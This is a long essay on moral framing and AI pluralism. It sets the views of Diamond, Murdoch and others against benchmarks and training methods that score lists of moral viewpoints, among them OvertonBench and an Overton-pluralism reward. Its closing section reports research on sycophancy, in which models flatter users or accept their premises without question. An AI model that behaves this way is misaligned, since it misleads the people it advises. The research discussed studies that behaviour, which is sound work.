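Singer (1980) responded to a version of the lightning example in which a car has hit a lamb, and a vegetarian of his kind should be happy to eat it. He asked why anyone would find that curious. For him vegetarianism is "a means to an end", and the lamb is a puzzle only for people who think that eating meat is always wrong. This shows that his position on lambs is consistent, but it doesn't address the human case. By the same reasoning, there would be nothing wrong in itself with eating a stranger who died in the accident, and Singer would have to attribute our reluctance to squeamishness or find another reason for it. *Eating Meat and Reading Diamond* (2008) draws its main lesson from the human case, and uses Diamond's paper to argue against the common philosophical opinion that being human plays no important role in moral thinking.

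Diamond herself discusses two other objections. She had denied that we can conclude, from a thing's capacity to suffer alone, that we ought not to make it suffer. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett told her this was so clearly false that she could not have meant it. She answers that the inference gets its force from ideas of human beings and animals that we silently read into it. Many readers will still side with Bennett. The second objection is that her approach might justify slavery, since people in a slave society learn what a slave is much as our children learn at the dinner table what an animal is. She replies that she isn't trying to justify anything at that point. Later she suggests that a slaveholder already understands what it is to respond to someone as a human being, and withholds part of that response from the slave. He might think a neighbour foolish for freeing his slaves, but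 he wouldn't think him mad, as he would if the neighbour had freed his cows.

Diamond concedes the most important limit of her approach, which is that it can't be used with a person "in whom there is no fellow-creature response". She thinks abstract principles of equality would move such a person even less, so she denies that her position is weaker than Singer's. She may be right about the psychology, but someone who feels nothing for cows can still follow Singer's argument and look for a mistake in it, and Diamond gives him much less argument to examine.

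### Differences of vision

Iris Murdoch's *Vision and Choice in Morality* (1956) is the most general of these challenges, since it concerns moral questions as such. Most people associate moral philosophy with questions about decisions, such as "should I be vegetarian?", an example from Cooper and Lawson-Frost's *Iris Murdoch on Moral Vision*. Murdoch objected to the view behind such questions, which she found above all in the work of R. M. Hare. On that view, people can in principle agree on the facts of a situation, each then chooses what to do and which principles to follow, and moral differences are differences in these choices.

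Murdoch thought that many moral differences begin in how people see the situation. Katsafanas (2024), in *Depth, Articulacy, and the Ego*, illustrates her idea with a man called Alfred who tells a joke based on racial stereotypes. Beatrice finds him repulsive and the joke an egregious breach of social norms, while Clarice finds him charming and playful. The usual question would be "Was it wrong for Alfred to tell the joke?", with answers such as that it was wrong because it hurt people, or fine because nobody was hurt. Murdoch would ask what each woman thinks is happening. Beatrice and Clarice can agree about every word Alfred spoke and still describe what he did differently, so they have no neutral set of facts on which to base a judgment.

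Murdoch wrote that a theory of ethics "should remain at the level of differences" and not look for a single form behind them (quoted in Banicki 2023). She also blamed the philosophy of her time for shrinking the moral vocabulary. People need words like "vulgar", "spontaneous" or "undignified" to say what they see. In *Companions in Love*, Bergqvist reads Murdoch's 1956 paper as an attack on the terms of the argument between Hare and Philippa Foot, because the usual division between objective facts and subjective values has no place for what Murdoch is describing.

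Murdoch's best-known example, from her later work, involves no decision. A mother-in-law thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law unpolished, undignified and tiresomely juvenile, but behaves beautifully towards her throughout. Over time she looks again, suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, and comes to see the younger woman as refreshingly simple and youthful. Her conduct doesn't change, yet most people would say that something morally important has happened. Asking "What should she do?" would not bring out this change, because she was already acting as she should.

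Murdoch reports the standard reply in her Yale Review essay *The Idea of Perfection*. It holds that a moral being is "essentially and inescapably an agent", so the right image for morality is movement, not vision. Beatrice has to laugh, protest or leave the room, however she sees Alfred. Murdoch can agree, because she thinks the way people see things largely determines what they do. But choice still matters even if it depends on vision, and two people who see a situation the same way can disagree about what to do next.

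In *Reconceiving Murdochian Realism*, Mason argues that Murdoch thought people's visions could be mistaken, not merely different. Realism, for Murdoch, means doing justice to whatever one is confronted with, and people can fail at that. On this reading, Clarice may be missing something about the joke. But nobody can check who is doing justice to Alfred without making another moral judgment.

### Why a verdict returns, and what it leaves out

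A sceptic could object that in all of these cases people eventually have to do one thing or another, whatever question they prefer to ask. Heinz gets the drug or doesn't, the pregnant woman has the abortion or doesn't, and everyone has to eat something for dinner. A list of verdicts with reasons can record what people think they should do. On this view, a reframing is only an unusual reason for an ordinary verdict, and a long enough list will include it.

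The first half of the complaint is largely right. Hursthouse insists that her theory answers "What should I do?", and Diamond writes about how to show someone that he ought not to eat meat. The mother-in-law is the exception, though even her new view would matter if her son asked for advice. But even when a view yields a verdict, stating that verdict with a short reason may not preserve the view. One way to test this is to write the entry and ask whether the dissenter would accept it.

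| Case | Nearest entry on a list | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hursthouse on abortion | It depends on the woman's reasons and circumstances | Which virtues and vices to look for |
| Amy on Heinz | No, he should get the druggist or someone else to help | That the druggist's failure to respond is the main problem |
| Diamond on meat | It is wrong, because animals are our fellow creatures | That being a fellow creature is not a feature from which a claim follows |
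| Murdoch on moral difference | None | Everything |

Hursthouse's view works well as an entry. The entry is conditional, like the good-life position on meat, and a second sentence could name the vices she has in mind. It could also easily include her statement that her approach leads to a variety of particular answers and no single right one. Her view fits a question about one woman's decision even better, because "That would be callous" is already a verdict with a reason.

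Amy's view also fits in the list, if whoever makes it is careful. Her "no" is a direct answer to the interviewer, and the rest of her reply is a corrective answer because it denies that theft and death are the only options. A second sentence can add that the druggist is the one in the wrong. But anyone who groups replies by verdict will put Amy with the people who say no because theft is illegal, even though she never mentioned the law when the interviewer asked her why.

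Diamond's view is harder to include. Under the broad reading of the Overton window, a response can state her negative claim, that capacities are the wrong place to start, but listing her positive view alongside others distorts it. A reader who has just seen suffering, rights and personhood will take "fellow creature" for one more feature that gives animals a claim, which is the approach she was rejecting. The list also makes her verdict look like a conclusion from that feature, although she says that people who regard animals as fellow creatures normally eat them. And it groups her with Singer because both think we shouldn't eat meat. A version she would recognise would have to explain her examples of the dead, funerals and pets, and probably include the poem, because she is trying to get readers to notice a response they already have.

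Murdoch's view cannot be listed as an answer at all, partly because it answers a different kind of question. "Moral differences are often differences of vision" is a theory about disagreement, and it would be odd to offer it to someone who wants to know whether a joke was wrong. Particular visions can be listed to some extent, for instance as "It was wrong, because it was demeaning". But Clarice would not accept "demeaning" as a description of the joke, and Beatrice would not accept "playful". Whoever writes the list has to describe the joke before giving any positions on it, and that description may already favour one side.

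## How systems build and score a list of views

To produce a list of views with an AI system, someone chooses the question, a model drafts the positions, and a filter may delete those that look like repeats. To grade the list, a developer needs a reference list to compare it with. Any of these steps can leave every position on the list answering the same underlying question.

Few researchers have worked on lists of views. Wu and Bodhwani counted only four entries on Overton pluralism, compared with 18 on distributional pluralism and 16 on steerable pluralism.

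### Asking one model

The simplest way to get a list is to ask a model for one. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) studied models that had started giving several views without being told to. It compared two versions of Llama 2, an early Meta model. The base version only continues text, while the chat version was trained by Meta to be a helpful assistant. Each version gave five responses to each of 434 short yes-or-no questions on controversial topics.

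The base model's responses averaged 37 words and mostly took one side, while the chat model's averaged 412 words and mostly presented both. The chat model's five responses to a question were also more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of words, their vocabulary overlap averaged 0.36, against 0.17 for the base model. Lake and colleagues conclude that training moved the variety from a collection of responses into each response, a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism.

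They also checked whether training had suppressed anything useful. For 50 open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated how helpful each base response was and how much of it the chat response already covered. The content missing from the chat responses was mostly unhelpful. This is reassuring about facts and advice, but GPT-4 may rate a response as less helpful because it changes the question. Suppose someone asks how to manage her time better, and the base response is that her employer gives her too much to do. If GPT-4 rates that response as unhelpful, its absence from the chat response won't count as a loss.

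To measure stance, Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 label every response to the 434 questions "yes", "no", "both" or "other", with "other" meaning that the response was off-topic or did not answer the question. One question was whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark. The reply that there was no ark rejects the question's premise, and neither obvious label fits it. Labelling it "no" groups it with replies from people who believe in the ark but think it carried no dinosaurs, while labelling it "other" groups it with off-topic replies. Responses that reframe the question without giving a verdict can only be labelled "other", so they count as failures to answer.

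The most pluralistic label is "both", which for a yes-or-no question means only that a response covers two verdicts. Poole-Dayan and colleagues object that such binary questions are unrealistic and unsuitable for a benchmark. Lake and colleagues, however, were studying how training changes responses, and four labels are enough to show a shift from covering one side to covering both.

When a model writes a whole list at once, it generates each position with the earlier ones in its context. If the first two positions on eating meat concern what animals can feel, a third about what animals can understand follows more easily than one about religious law. The same process of accommodation affects a reader of the list. Asking for ten positions instead of four may therefore only add positions about other features of animals. Wu and Bodhwani warn that neither the number of views a model generates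 nor the variety of its wording shows that it has covered the views people actually hold.

### Asking several models

Feng and colleagues introduced Modular Pluralism in 2024. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) describes it as a system in which a main language model collaborates with several smaller ones, each trained on text associated with a particular community. A further model merges their contributions into one response. When Fu and colleagues rebuilt the system for comparison, they trained six community models and used Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, to do the merging.

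This design helps with framing because the community models don't have to continue one another's lists. A model trained on the writing of a religious community might answer the question about meat by discussing what a household has promised to observe. But every community model still receives the same question, and the model that merges their answers has to make them fit together. It could easily turn a paragraph about a household's promise into "From a religious perspective, eating meat is wrong because it violates a duty." That would keep the verdict but present the promise as one more reason for condemning an act.

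The usual tests of Modular Pluralism would not detect this. Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe two such tests. One checks whether a response entails values from a fixed inventory. In the other, people or GPT-4 read two responses and choose the more pluralistic one. A judge might well prefer a response that kept the household's promise intact, but the test would record only which response the judge chose.

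### Training a model on a reference list

Fu and colleagues tried to get the same breadth from a single small model without instructing it to be pluralistic. They used reinforcement learning in which a program scores the responses. The score depends on a reference list, so most decisions about framing come before training starts.

Fu and colleagues took their list from ValuePrism, a dataset that Sorensen and others published in 2024. It pairs everyday situations with values, rights and duties that might bear on them. A language model generated these considerations with short explanations, and human annotators then assessed them. Fu and colleagues rewrote each consideration to fit a template that names a perspective and then explains it. The result was 31,028 situations, each with a list of perspectives.

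Many of the perspectives repeated one another, so Fu and colleagues removed the repeats in two steps. They first used a program that represents each explanation as a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are. If the similarity was above 0.65, they ran Qwen3-14B three times to check whether the two explanations expressed "the same meaning or perspective", and deleted one if the output was yes at least twice. On 100 pairs that people had labelled, the model's labels matched theirs 90.5 percent of the time. The filter found repeats in 16,123 situations, just over half of the total.

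Fu and colleagues give an example in which several perspectives share the claim that someone has violated property rights, some in legal terms and some in moral ones. They treat the difference in framing as superficial and count the perspectives as repeats. That is often reasonable, because a reader gains little from reading twice that a thief has wronged the owner. But the answer to a moral question may not settle the legal one. Hursthouse, for example, discussed whether a woman acts well in having an abortion while leaving open what the law should be. A filter that compared only the "core idea" might merge an entry on one question with an entry on the other.

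The filter alone probably does limited damage, since it examines only pairs that are already similar. A position about religious law would likely survive alongside one about animal pain. The next step is more concerning. Fu and colleagues discarded situations with only one or two perspectives left and had Qwen3-14B add to those with three or four until each had five. They showed the model the existing perspectives and asked for "unique" additions, which ruled out repetition but didn't require a different way of posing the problem. Human annotators then reviewed and lightly edited the additions. This affected 3,284 situations.

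Training then rewards a response *a* mainly for how much of the reference list it covers:

$$r_{\text{cov}}(a) = \frac{\text{number of reference perspectives matched}}{\text{number of reference perspectives}}$$

A generated perspective matches a reference only if each is the other's closest counterpart and their similarity is above a threshold. The program then removes the pair and looks for the next, so one vague sentence can't match several references. Before comparing sentences, it masks frequent words from the prompt. Fu and colleagues found that references often reuse the question's words or stock moral and legal expressions, and that several may open with the same phrases before their arguments diverge. This shared wording makes matching harder, but it also weakly suggests that the references for a situation may share a framing.

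A smaller reward goes to uniqueness, $r_{\text{uniq}}$, the number of distinct perspectives in the response divided by the total number. Coverage can earn a response up to 1.5 points and uniqueness up to 0.3, so the total is roughly

$$1.5\, r_{\text{cov}} + 0.3\, r_{\text{uniq}} + f,$$

where $f$ is a reward of up to 0.2 for correct format, part of which depends on following the template. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

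Suppose a response's five perspectives match all five references, and the reference list lacks a particular reframing. Replacing one perspective with that reframing lowers coverage from 1 to 0.8, which reduces the reward by about $1.5 \times 0.2 = 0.3$, as much as a response can ever earn for uniqueness. (The actual reward changes in steps, so the loss would vary.) Adding the reframing as a sixth perspective leaves coverage and uniqueness at 1, so the response gains nothing. A reframing on the reference list would earn the same as any other entry, so the algorithm could teach a model to vary its framings if someone supplied suitable references.

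When Fu and colleagues trained a model without a reward for uniqueness, its responses kept getting longer and repetition inflated its coverage. Adding the reward stabilised the length and raised the share of distinct perspectives on the five-perspective test from 91.4 to 97.7 percent. A reward for varied framings would need a similar safeguard, because a model could easily pad its list by restating one position in legal, moral and religious language.

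Fu and colleagues tested the trained models in three ways. They had GPT-5.4 rate the responses for general qualities such as helpfulness and clarity. To measure coverage, they used situations held back from their own dataset and had a separate model estimate the probability that a response implied each reference perspective, a measure called entailment. They also used questions from Poole-Dayan and colleagues' OvertonBench, a benchmark with reference viewpoints that come from people, and had another language model estimate whether those people would feel represented.

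| System | Average entailment score, own dataset | Score on OvertonBench questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B, told to give several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism, as rebuilt | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training clearly helped Qwen3-8B, a small model, on both measures in the table. It beat GPT-5.4 on situations like those it had trained on, but not on the OvertonBench questions. So some of what it learned was probably specific to how ValuePrism lists considerations. The comparison can't show how much of that was framing, because the tests also differ in their topics, reference lists and scoring models.

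### What an entailment test can recognise

A program can easily apply entailment tests to thousands of responses. The tests work well if the inventory contains the right entries and the response states its positions plainly. But the inventory then defines the Overton window, so a response gets no credit for a reasonable view that the inventory omits. Poole-Dayan and colleagues criticise ValuePrism for concentrating on moral dilemmas and not being grounded in real human data. Fu and colleagues, who rely on it, concede that it may lean towards the values of majority groups.

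Shared framing is a more serious problem when more people would reject the question behind the inventory. For ValuePrism that question is roughly "Which values, rights and duties bear on this situation?" This is much broader than the meat list's question, which asks what features of an animal give it claims. A religious prohibition can appear as a duty, and concern about land use as a value. The callousness and selfishness that Hursthouse discusses could be covered by the values they violate. Most people could therefore answer ValuePrism's question without leaving out much of their view.

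Diamond's view would be harder to list, because an entry such as "respect for fellow creatures" would turn her account of how we see animals into a value to weigh against others. The list could include "care for one's family" from Amy's answer, but not her point that the druggist is the one failing to respond. A response that reported either view faithfully might not entail any item on the list, while a cruder version would easily match one. The distorted version would then score higher, though only for the minority of views that can't be accurately restated as considerations.

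According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), the newer benchmark *PluralEval* extracts "atomic opinions" from natural crowd discussions, groups them into reference clusters, and uses a model to judge which clusters a response expresses. People in these discussions can reject the question, so the material can include reframings. But the extraction may split a reframing into separate opinions, such as "Meat is wrong for us" and "our community made a promise", and a response might express both without connecting them.

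### How OvertonBench finds its viewpoints

Poole-Dayan and colleagues avoid a fixed inventory by asking people whether a response represents them. Their coverage measure, for a model $\mathcal{M}$ and a question *x*, is

$$\text{Coverage}(\mathcal{M},x) = \frac{1}{|W(x)|}\sum_{y \in W(x)} \mathbf{1}\{y \in \mathcal{M}(x)\}$$

Here $|W(x)|$ is the number of viewpoints in the window, and the term in braces is 1 if the response covers viewpoint *y* and 0 otherwise. A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all questions.

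The formula leaves open how to find the viewpoints and how to tell whether a response covers them. To settle both, the team recruited 1,208 English-speaking participants in the United States, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each participant answered three of 60 questions, and for each one she did the following:

1. She wrote her own view in 75 to 300 characters.
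2. She read responses from eight language models and rated from 1 to 5 how far each represented her perspective.
3. She voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other people.

An algorithm then grouped participants who voted similarly, and each group counted as a viewpoint. A response covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating of the response is at least 4 ("mostly represented"). This method doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which values a view may appeal to, or a program to judge whether one sentence implies another.

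The groups seem to reflect real differences in opinion, since members approved 85 percent of statements from their own group and 49 percent of those from other groups. The second figure is fairly high, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that neighbouring groups may hold similar views with subtle differences. People can also agree with a statement for different reasons, which their votes don't record. A woman who opposes eating meat because of her religion and a man who opposes it because animals suffer might both agree that people should give it up.

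Fifteen of the questions came from a set of 30 political questions, which the team had narrowed down after a pilot study with 100 people. They dropped a question if nearly everyone agreed on it, if people thought it unimportant, or if an overwhelming number chose a neutral stance over a liberal or conservative one. This filter makes sense in a search for disagreement, but it may also have removed some questions whose framing people disputed, because "neutral" was the closest available choice for someone who rejected both sides.

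The other 45 questions came from an international collection and covered subjects such as family, work and religion. Several are open enough to allow very different framings, such as "What do you think is important in a relationship?" Others rule out alternatives, as Kohlberg's dilemma does. One asks whether it is valid to steal from a supermarket with no money, no job and no other way to subsist, which excludes options such as the food banks Amy would presumably ask about.

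### The gun question

OvertonBench's gun question, which offers a choice between stricter control and broad Second Amendment rights, shows how a reframing would fare. The benchmark had 1,208 participants who answered three questions each, or about 60 people per question. The largest of the six groups on guns, about 61 percent of respondents, wanted stricter laws to reduce violence. A mixed group of about 5 percent, or roughly three people, accepted the need for regulation but also affirmed Second Amendment rights.

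People who hold the mixed viewpoint affirm both sides, rejecting the choice the question offers. OvertonBench counted this as a viewpoint like any other, so its method is closer to the broad reading of the window than to the narrow one. But people who hold the mixed viewpoint keep the question's framing of the issue as regulation against a constitutional right.

A participant might write: "This is a false choice. We can have tougher background checks and keep the right to own a gun. What matters is who decides, and I think that should be each town." At about 160 characters, this fits easily within the limit, though Diamond's examples of funerals, pets and the dead would not. But her group depends on how she votes on other people's statements, not on what she wrote. If the statements she sees are all for or against stricter laws, she will probably vote much as the mixed group does and be placed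 in it.

She would form a visible group only if other participants shared her view. Later participants could vote on what earlier ones had written, so if several people wrote that towns should decide, votes on their statements could separate those who agreed from everyone else. But the earliest participants voted on statements the team had supplied. For the political questions, these came from people in the pilot study. For the other 45 questions, a language model wrote eight statements each, imitating the style and values of human examples. The model's statements gave early participants a variety of positions to vote on, but those positions may have stayed within the model's own framing.

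Suppose she reads a model's response that never mentions who should decide, and rates it 1. In a group of three, the response would fail even if the other two members rated it 5, because the average would be 3.67. In the largest group, with about 36 members, the average would still be 4.11 if the other 35 averaged 4.2, so the response would count as representing her. If the rest still averaged 4.2, it would take three ratings of 1 for the response to fail.

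Unusual views can benefit from the unweighted score because it counts every group equally, however small. On universal basic income, one model covered only one of six viewpoints, and that viewpoint accounted for 1.7 percent of participants, or one person in a sample of about 60. That person counted for as much as the largest group. A single participant who framed the question differently could therefore make up a sixth of the window, provided their votes set them apart. With so little support, their view would have to count as reasonable because of the evidence for it, not its popularity. The score weighted by group size would give it almost no weight.

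On the gun question, OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of the six viewpoints, for a score of 0.33, and the other seven models scored zero. Those seven failed to satisfy even the majority who wanted stricter laws. One reason may be that a balanced response leaves every group feeling only partly represented, so they all rate it 3. Models often miss the largest group, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest this is because ratings vary more in a larger group. With either explanation, a zero on this question is not evidence that a model left out a framing.

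### What the scores can tell us about framing

Across all 60 questions, the eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. A response that always covered exactly one viewpoint would score 0.17. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also pooled the models, counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight covered it. The pooled score was 0.69, so on an average question nearly a third of the viewpoints were not covered by any model.

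That third may be the views that reject a framing all the models share. The models came from American and Chinese companies and still missed the same viewpoints, which is consistent with a shared framing. But a group can also go uncovered because its view is rare, because a response mentions its view too briefly, or because its members are hard to please. A high score wouldn't show that the answers varied the framing either, since every group may have accepted the question as posed.

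*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) criticises the score for always improving as a response adds perspectives, even though adding one group's view may make another group like the response less, and longer responses are harder to read. The formula does always reward added perspectives if we treat the viewpoints a response covers as a simple list. This is less clearly true of the human study, where an unwelcome addition could lower a group's rating below 4. Length matters more for framing, because explaining five ways of posing a question takes more room than listing five verdicts.

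Human studies are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also built an automated version for the political questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicts how a participant would rate a response, given what she wrote and how she rated the other seven. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Averaging her other seven ratings was nearly as good, with an error of 0.70. The predicted and human rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.88, so the automated version is useful for comparing broadly similar systems.

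Predicting a participant's rating from her other ratings and her written answer would probably be less reliable for a response that posed the question in a new way. If all seven responses she rated share the same framing, it is hard to tell from her ratings how she would rate a response with a different one. Her written answer might help, but only if she mentioned the framing she wanted. A developer testing such a response would do better to collect new ratings from people.

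Poole-Dayan and colleagues have made their data public, so researchers could also use it to study framing. They could mark the written answers that correct the question or treat it as being about something else, and check whether the people who wrote them felt less represented than others who reached similar verdicts. The study collected about 3,600 answers and 28,992 ratings. If one answer in twenty reframed the question, there would be about 180 such answers and 1,450 ratings, enough for a rough comparison across the whole set but not for most single questions.

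The re-analysis would find only the reframings that occurred to Americans who had just read a question and had 300 characters to answer it. Measures built for framing can be used to look for other reframings. But participants answered before they saw any of the models' responses, so their framing did not come from those responses, though it may have come from the question.

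## Measuring whether moral answers share a framing

Two people can vote the same way on every statement in OvertonBench and still have different questions about guns in mind. To measure framing, researchers need to separate the question someone is answering from her verdict. Communication research, linguistics and information theory each have a tool they could adapt.

### Instruments for detecting a framing

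In a passage quoted in *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, the communication scholar Robert Entman defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient. A frame can define a problem, identify its causes, evaluate them morally and recommend a remedy. His example was the "cold war" frame in American news about foreign affairs. Journalists who used it treated certain civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and favoured American support for the other side.

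All four positions on eating meat define the problem in the same way, as whether we are violating a claim that animals have on us. They differ in their moral evaluation, and so in the remedy, which might be to give up meat, reform the farms or change nothing. Entman's first function, defining the problem, is therefore closest to what this report calls a framing, and his third, moral evaluation, is closest to a verdict.

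Mulder, Inel and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces*, used the four functions to diversify news recommendations. They worked with 214 Dutch opinion pieces on four topics, such as the coronavirus and the American elections. Three experts on news helped them work out where each function usually appears in an opinion piece. A program then measured how far apart any two articles were on each function:

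- Problem definition: how much the topics of the title and opening paragraphs differ.
- Causes: how little the subject categories of the middle paragraphs overlap.
- Moral evaluation: how much the tone differs between middle paragraphs on similar subjects.
- Remedy: how little the subject categories of the closing suggestions overlap.

The program calculated a weighted sum of the four distances and favoured articles unlike those already on the list. Ranking by diversity alone, rather than by relevance alone, raised the average diversity of three-article lists from 0.55 to 0.79 and lowered their relevance from 0.58 to 0.27.

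The diversity score, however, was based only on topics and broad subject areas, not on causes, evaluations or remedies. It used the same topic model that the program had used to compare problem definitions. When Mulder and colleagues tuned the weights, moral evaluation received 0.1, the lowest value they allowed, for all four topics. So the result shows that the lists covered a wider range of topics, but not that they framed an issue in more ways.

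A tool called QUDsim is a better fit for moral framing. Namuduri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *QUDsim*, compared texts by the questions they answer, drawing on Roberts's theory of discourse and Hamblin's idea that a question is a set of alternative answers. Two texts count as similar if they answer the same questions, even when their answers differ. The comparison has three steps:

1. GPT-4o divides each text into segments on a single topic and removes names, places and other details.
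2. It writes one or two questions that each segment answers.
3. It finds the sentences in the other text that directly answer each question.

The similarity of segment $S_i$ in one text to segment $T_j$ in the other is

$$\text{sim}(S_i \to T_j) = \frac{1}{|Q_i|}\sum_{q \in Q_i}\frac{|A_q \cap T_j|}{|A_q|}$$

where $Q_i$ is the set of questions from $S_i$ and $A_q$ is the set of sentences in the second text that answer question $q$. Suppose a paragraph about animal pain yields the single question "What makes eating an animal wrong?" If four sentences in another text answer it, and three of them are in the same paragraph, the similarity to that paragraph is 0.75. The program also calculates the similarity in the other direction and takes the harmonic mean of the two. If the reverse figure were 0.5, the result would be 0.6.

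Namuduri and colleagues applied this to 100 obituaries, stories and blog posts, 90 by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash and 10 by people. The models reused the same structures more than people did. For example, Gemini wrote one story in which the head of NASA tells the incoming president why officials hide that the Earth is flat, and another in which the secret is that the Earth is the centre of the solar system. Both stories covered the briefing, how and why officials had kept the secret, and the burden of preventing social upheaval. GPT-4o's flat-Earth story did the same, while a person given the same prompt wrote a series of memories.

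QUDsim is still crude. Six linguistics students matched segments by hand, and QUDsim's matches had an F1 score of 0.38 against theirs, where 1 would be perfect. Simply asking GPT-4o-mini how similar two segments were gave a score of 0.36. The students also often disagreed with one another about which sentences answered a question.

Moral answers would create two further problems. First, the program's questions could be too general or too specific. If it writes "What reason does the writer give?", positions on religious law and on pain both answer it, and every list seems to share a framing. If it writes "How much pain does a cow feel?", hardly any positions share one. Second, the program might count "Nothing about the animal settles it" as an answer to "Which feature of the animal settles it?", although the speaker is rejecting that question. An adapted version would have to separate direct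 answers from corrective ones.

Once someone has labelled the framings, entropy can show how much of a list's variety comes from them. The entropy of a variable $X$, in bits, is $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$. It is zero if every item is the same, and it increases as the items become more numerous and more evenly spread. If $F$ is the framing of a position and $V$ its verdict, a standard identity called the chain rule divides the total variety into two parts:

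$$H(F,V) = H(F) + H(V \mid F)$$

Variety in a set of moral answers has two parts, the variety of framings and the variety of verdicts within each framing. In one hypothetical set of answers about eating meat, four verdicts are equally common: always wrong, always permissible, permissible from good farms, and permissible only in need. All of these answers concern the claims of animals. In a second set, half the answers concern animals' claims and half concern a household's religious law, and each half divides evenly between "wrong" and "permissible".

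| Set of answers | $H(F)$ | $H(V \mid F)$ | Total | Verdicts alone, $H(V)$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One framing, four verdicts | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two framings, two verdicts in each | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Each set contains four equally likely combinations of framing and verdict, so each totals 2 bits. Only the second set varies in framing, but a researcher who counted verdicts alone would conclude that it was less varied than the first.

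The figures depend on how people label the framings. If the label is the question the positions share, the original four positions on meat have a framing entropy of 0. If the label is the feature each position relies on, two positions are labelled pain, one a life of its own and one personhood, and the entropy is 1.5 bits. A lone reframing also produces lower entropy in a longer list. One reframing among four positions gives 0.81 bits and one among ten gives 0.47, although a reader might learn just as much from the reframing in the longer list.

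### Which moral theories models use

Much of the research on models' moral explanations labels the theory or principle behind them, which is closer to labelling features than questions. These studies find a good deal of similarity.

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave 13 open models moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish and asked whether an action was permissible. The models' judgments depended heavily on the language. Speakers of each language had judged one set of the dilemmas, and the models' F1 score for matching those judgments ranged from 0.75 in English to 0.32 in Hindi.

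The explanations varied less. Farid and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to score explanations against ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much well-being they produce, had the largest share in five of the six languages, with shares of 0.38 to 0.56. Deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules, led in Hindi with 0.38. Divine command theory, which bases right and wrong on what God commands, never exceeded 0.03, even in Arabic. So someone who follows religious law on food might rarely see her own way of reasoning in these explanations, though the dilemmas may also have given little reason to use it.

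These framework scores can't show that different models share a framework, because they all come from one model, Qwen-3.5-27B, which had the best average performance of the 13. An expert checked 40 explanations and differed from Llama's scores by an average of 0.07 in English and 0.14 in Hindi, so the labels are least reliable for Hindi, the one exception to the pattern.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, compared models with one another using Kohlberg's stages of moral development. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including Heinz's, and had other models assign each of the more than 600 responses to a stage. Stages 5 and 6, where people reason from abstract principles, accounted for 86 percent of the responses, compared with only about 20 percent in the human figures they used.

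Model size had a statistically significant but small effect, explaining about 5 percent of the variation. Even the smallest model, Ministral 8B, had an average stage of 5.17. Models averaged 5.61 when asked to respond as a moral philosopher and 5.20 when given a plain request, but the differences between prompting styles were not statistically significant.

Because the stages also varied little from one dilemma to another, Kasat and colleagues call the responses "logically indistinguishable". That goes too far, since two stage 5 answers can appeal to different principles and reach opposite verdicts. The scale can also miss differences in framing. Gilligan argues that Amy's answer about Heinz scored low because she was answering a different question. Only 4 percent of the models' responses fell in stages 1 to 3, where hers did, so probably few resembled it. But a more polished answer about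 relationships could have reached stage 5, and its score would not distinguish it from an answer about rights.

Models switch between moral theories. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) asked models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save, in 640 versions of the scenario. A judge model matched the models' reasoning to a list of 16 rationales. Eight were consequentialist (concerned with outcomes), such as saving the most lives, and eight were deontological, such as protecting the vulnerable.

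Samway and colleagues subtracted the share of deontological reasons from the share of consequentialist ones, which gives a score between −1 and +1. The average was +0.052 when models reasoned before deciding, which is close to even, although the abstract says that this reasoning tends to favour deontology. It was +0.230 when models decided first and explained afterwards. Every model used more deontological reasons when the two groups were the same size, and more consequentialist ones when the sizes differed. Samway and colleagues conclude that models adapt their ethical framework to the situation, and the result is good evidence that models don't always apply the same theory.

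It is weaker evidence that they vary the framing. Saving the most people, saving those with the longest lives ahead of them and saving the most vulnerable all answer the same question: which characteristics of the people in the road should decide who lives? Answers can alternate between consequentialism and deontology without changing that question, much as the suffering and rights positions on meat share a question of their own. Of the 16 rationales, picking at random comes closest to rejecting the question about characteristics.

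The procedure also left little room for a reframing. If a model refused, or did not give its reasoning and decision in the required format, Samway and colleagues tried again, up to ten times. If a model had replied only that the real issue was who had allowed an unsafe car on the road, its answer would not have counted.

### Accepting the user's premises

Research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter or agree with users, comes closer to measuring framing. *ELEPHANT* (2025) defines social sycophancy as excessively preserving a user's self-image, and one of its measures is whether a response accepts the user's framing. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) applies this measure to relationship advice and describes accepting the framing as adopting the user's stated premises, implicitly or explicitly, without questioning them. If a user asks how to stop her husband sulking, a response that suggests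 ways to cheer him up accepts her framing, while one that asks whether he has a reason to be upset challenges it.

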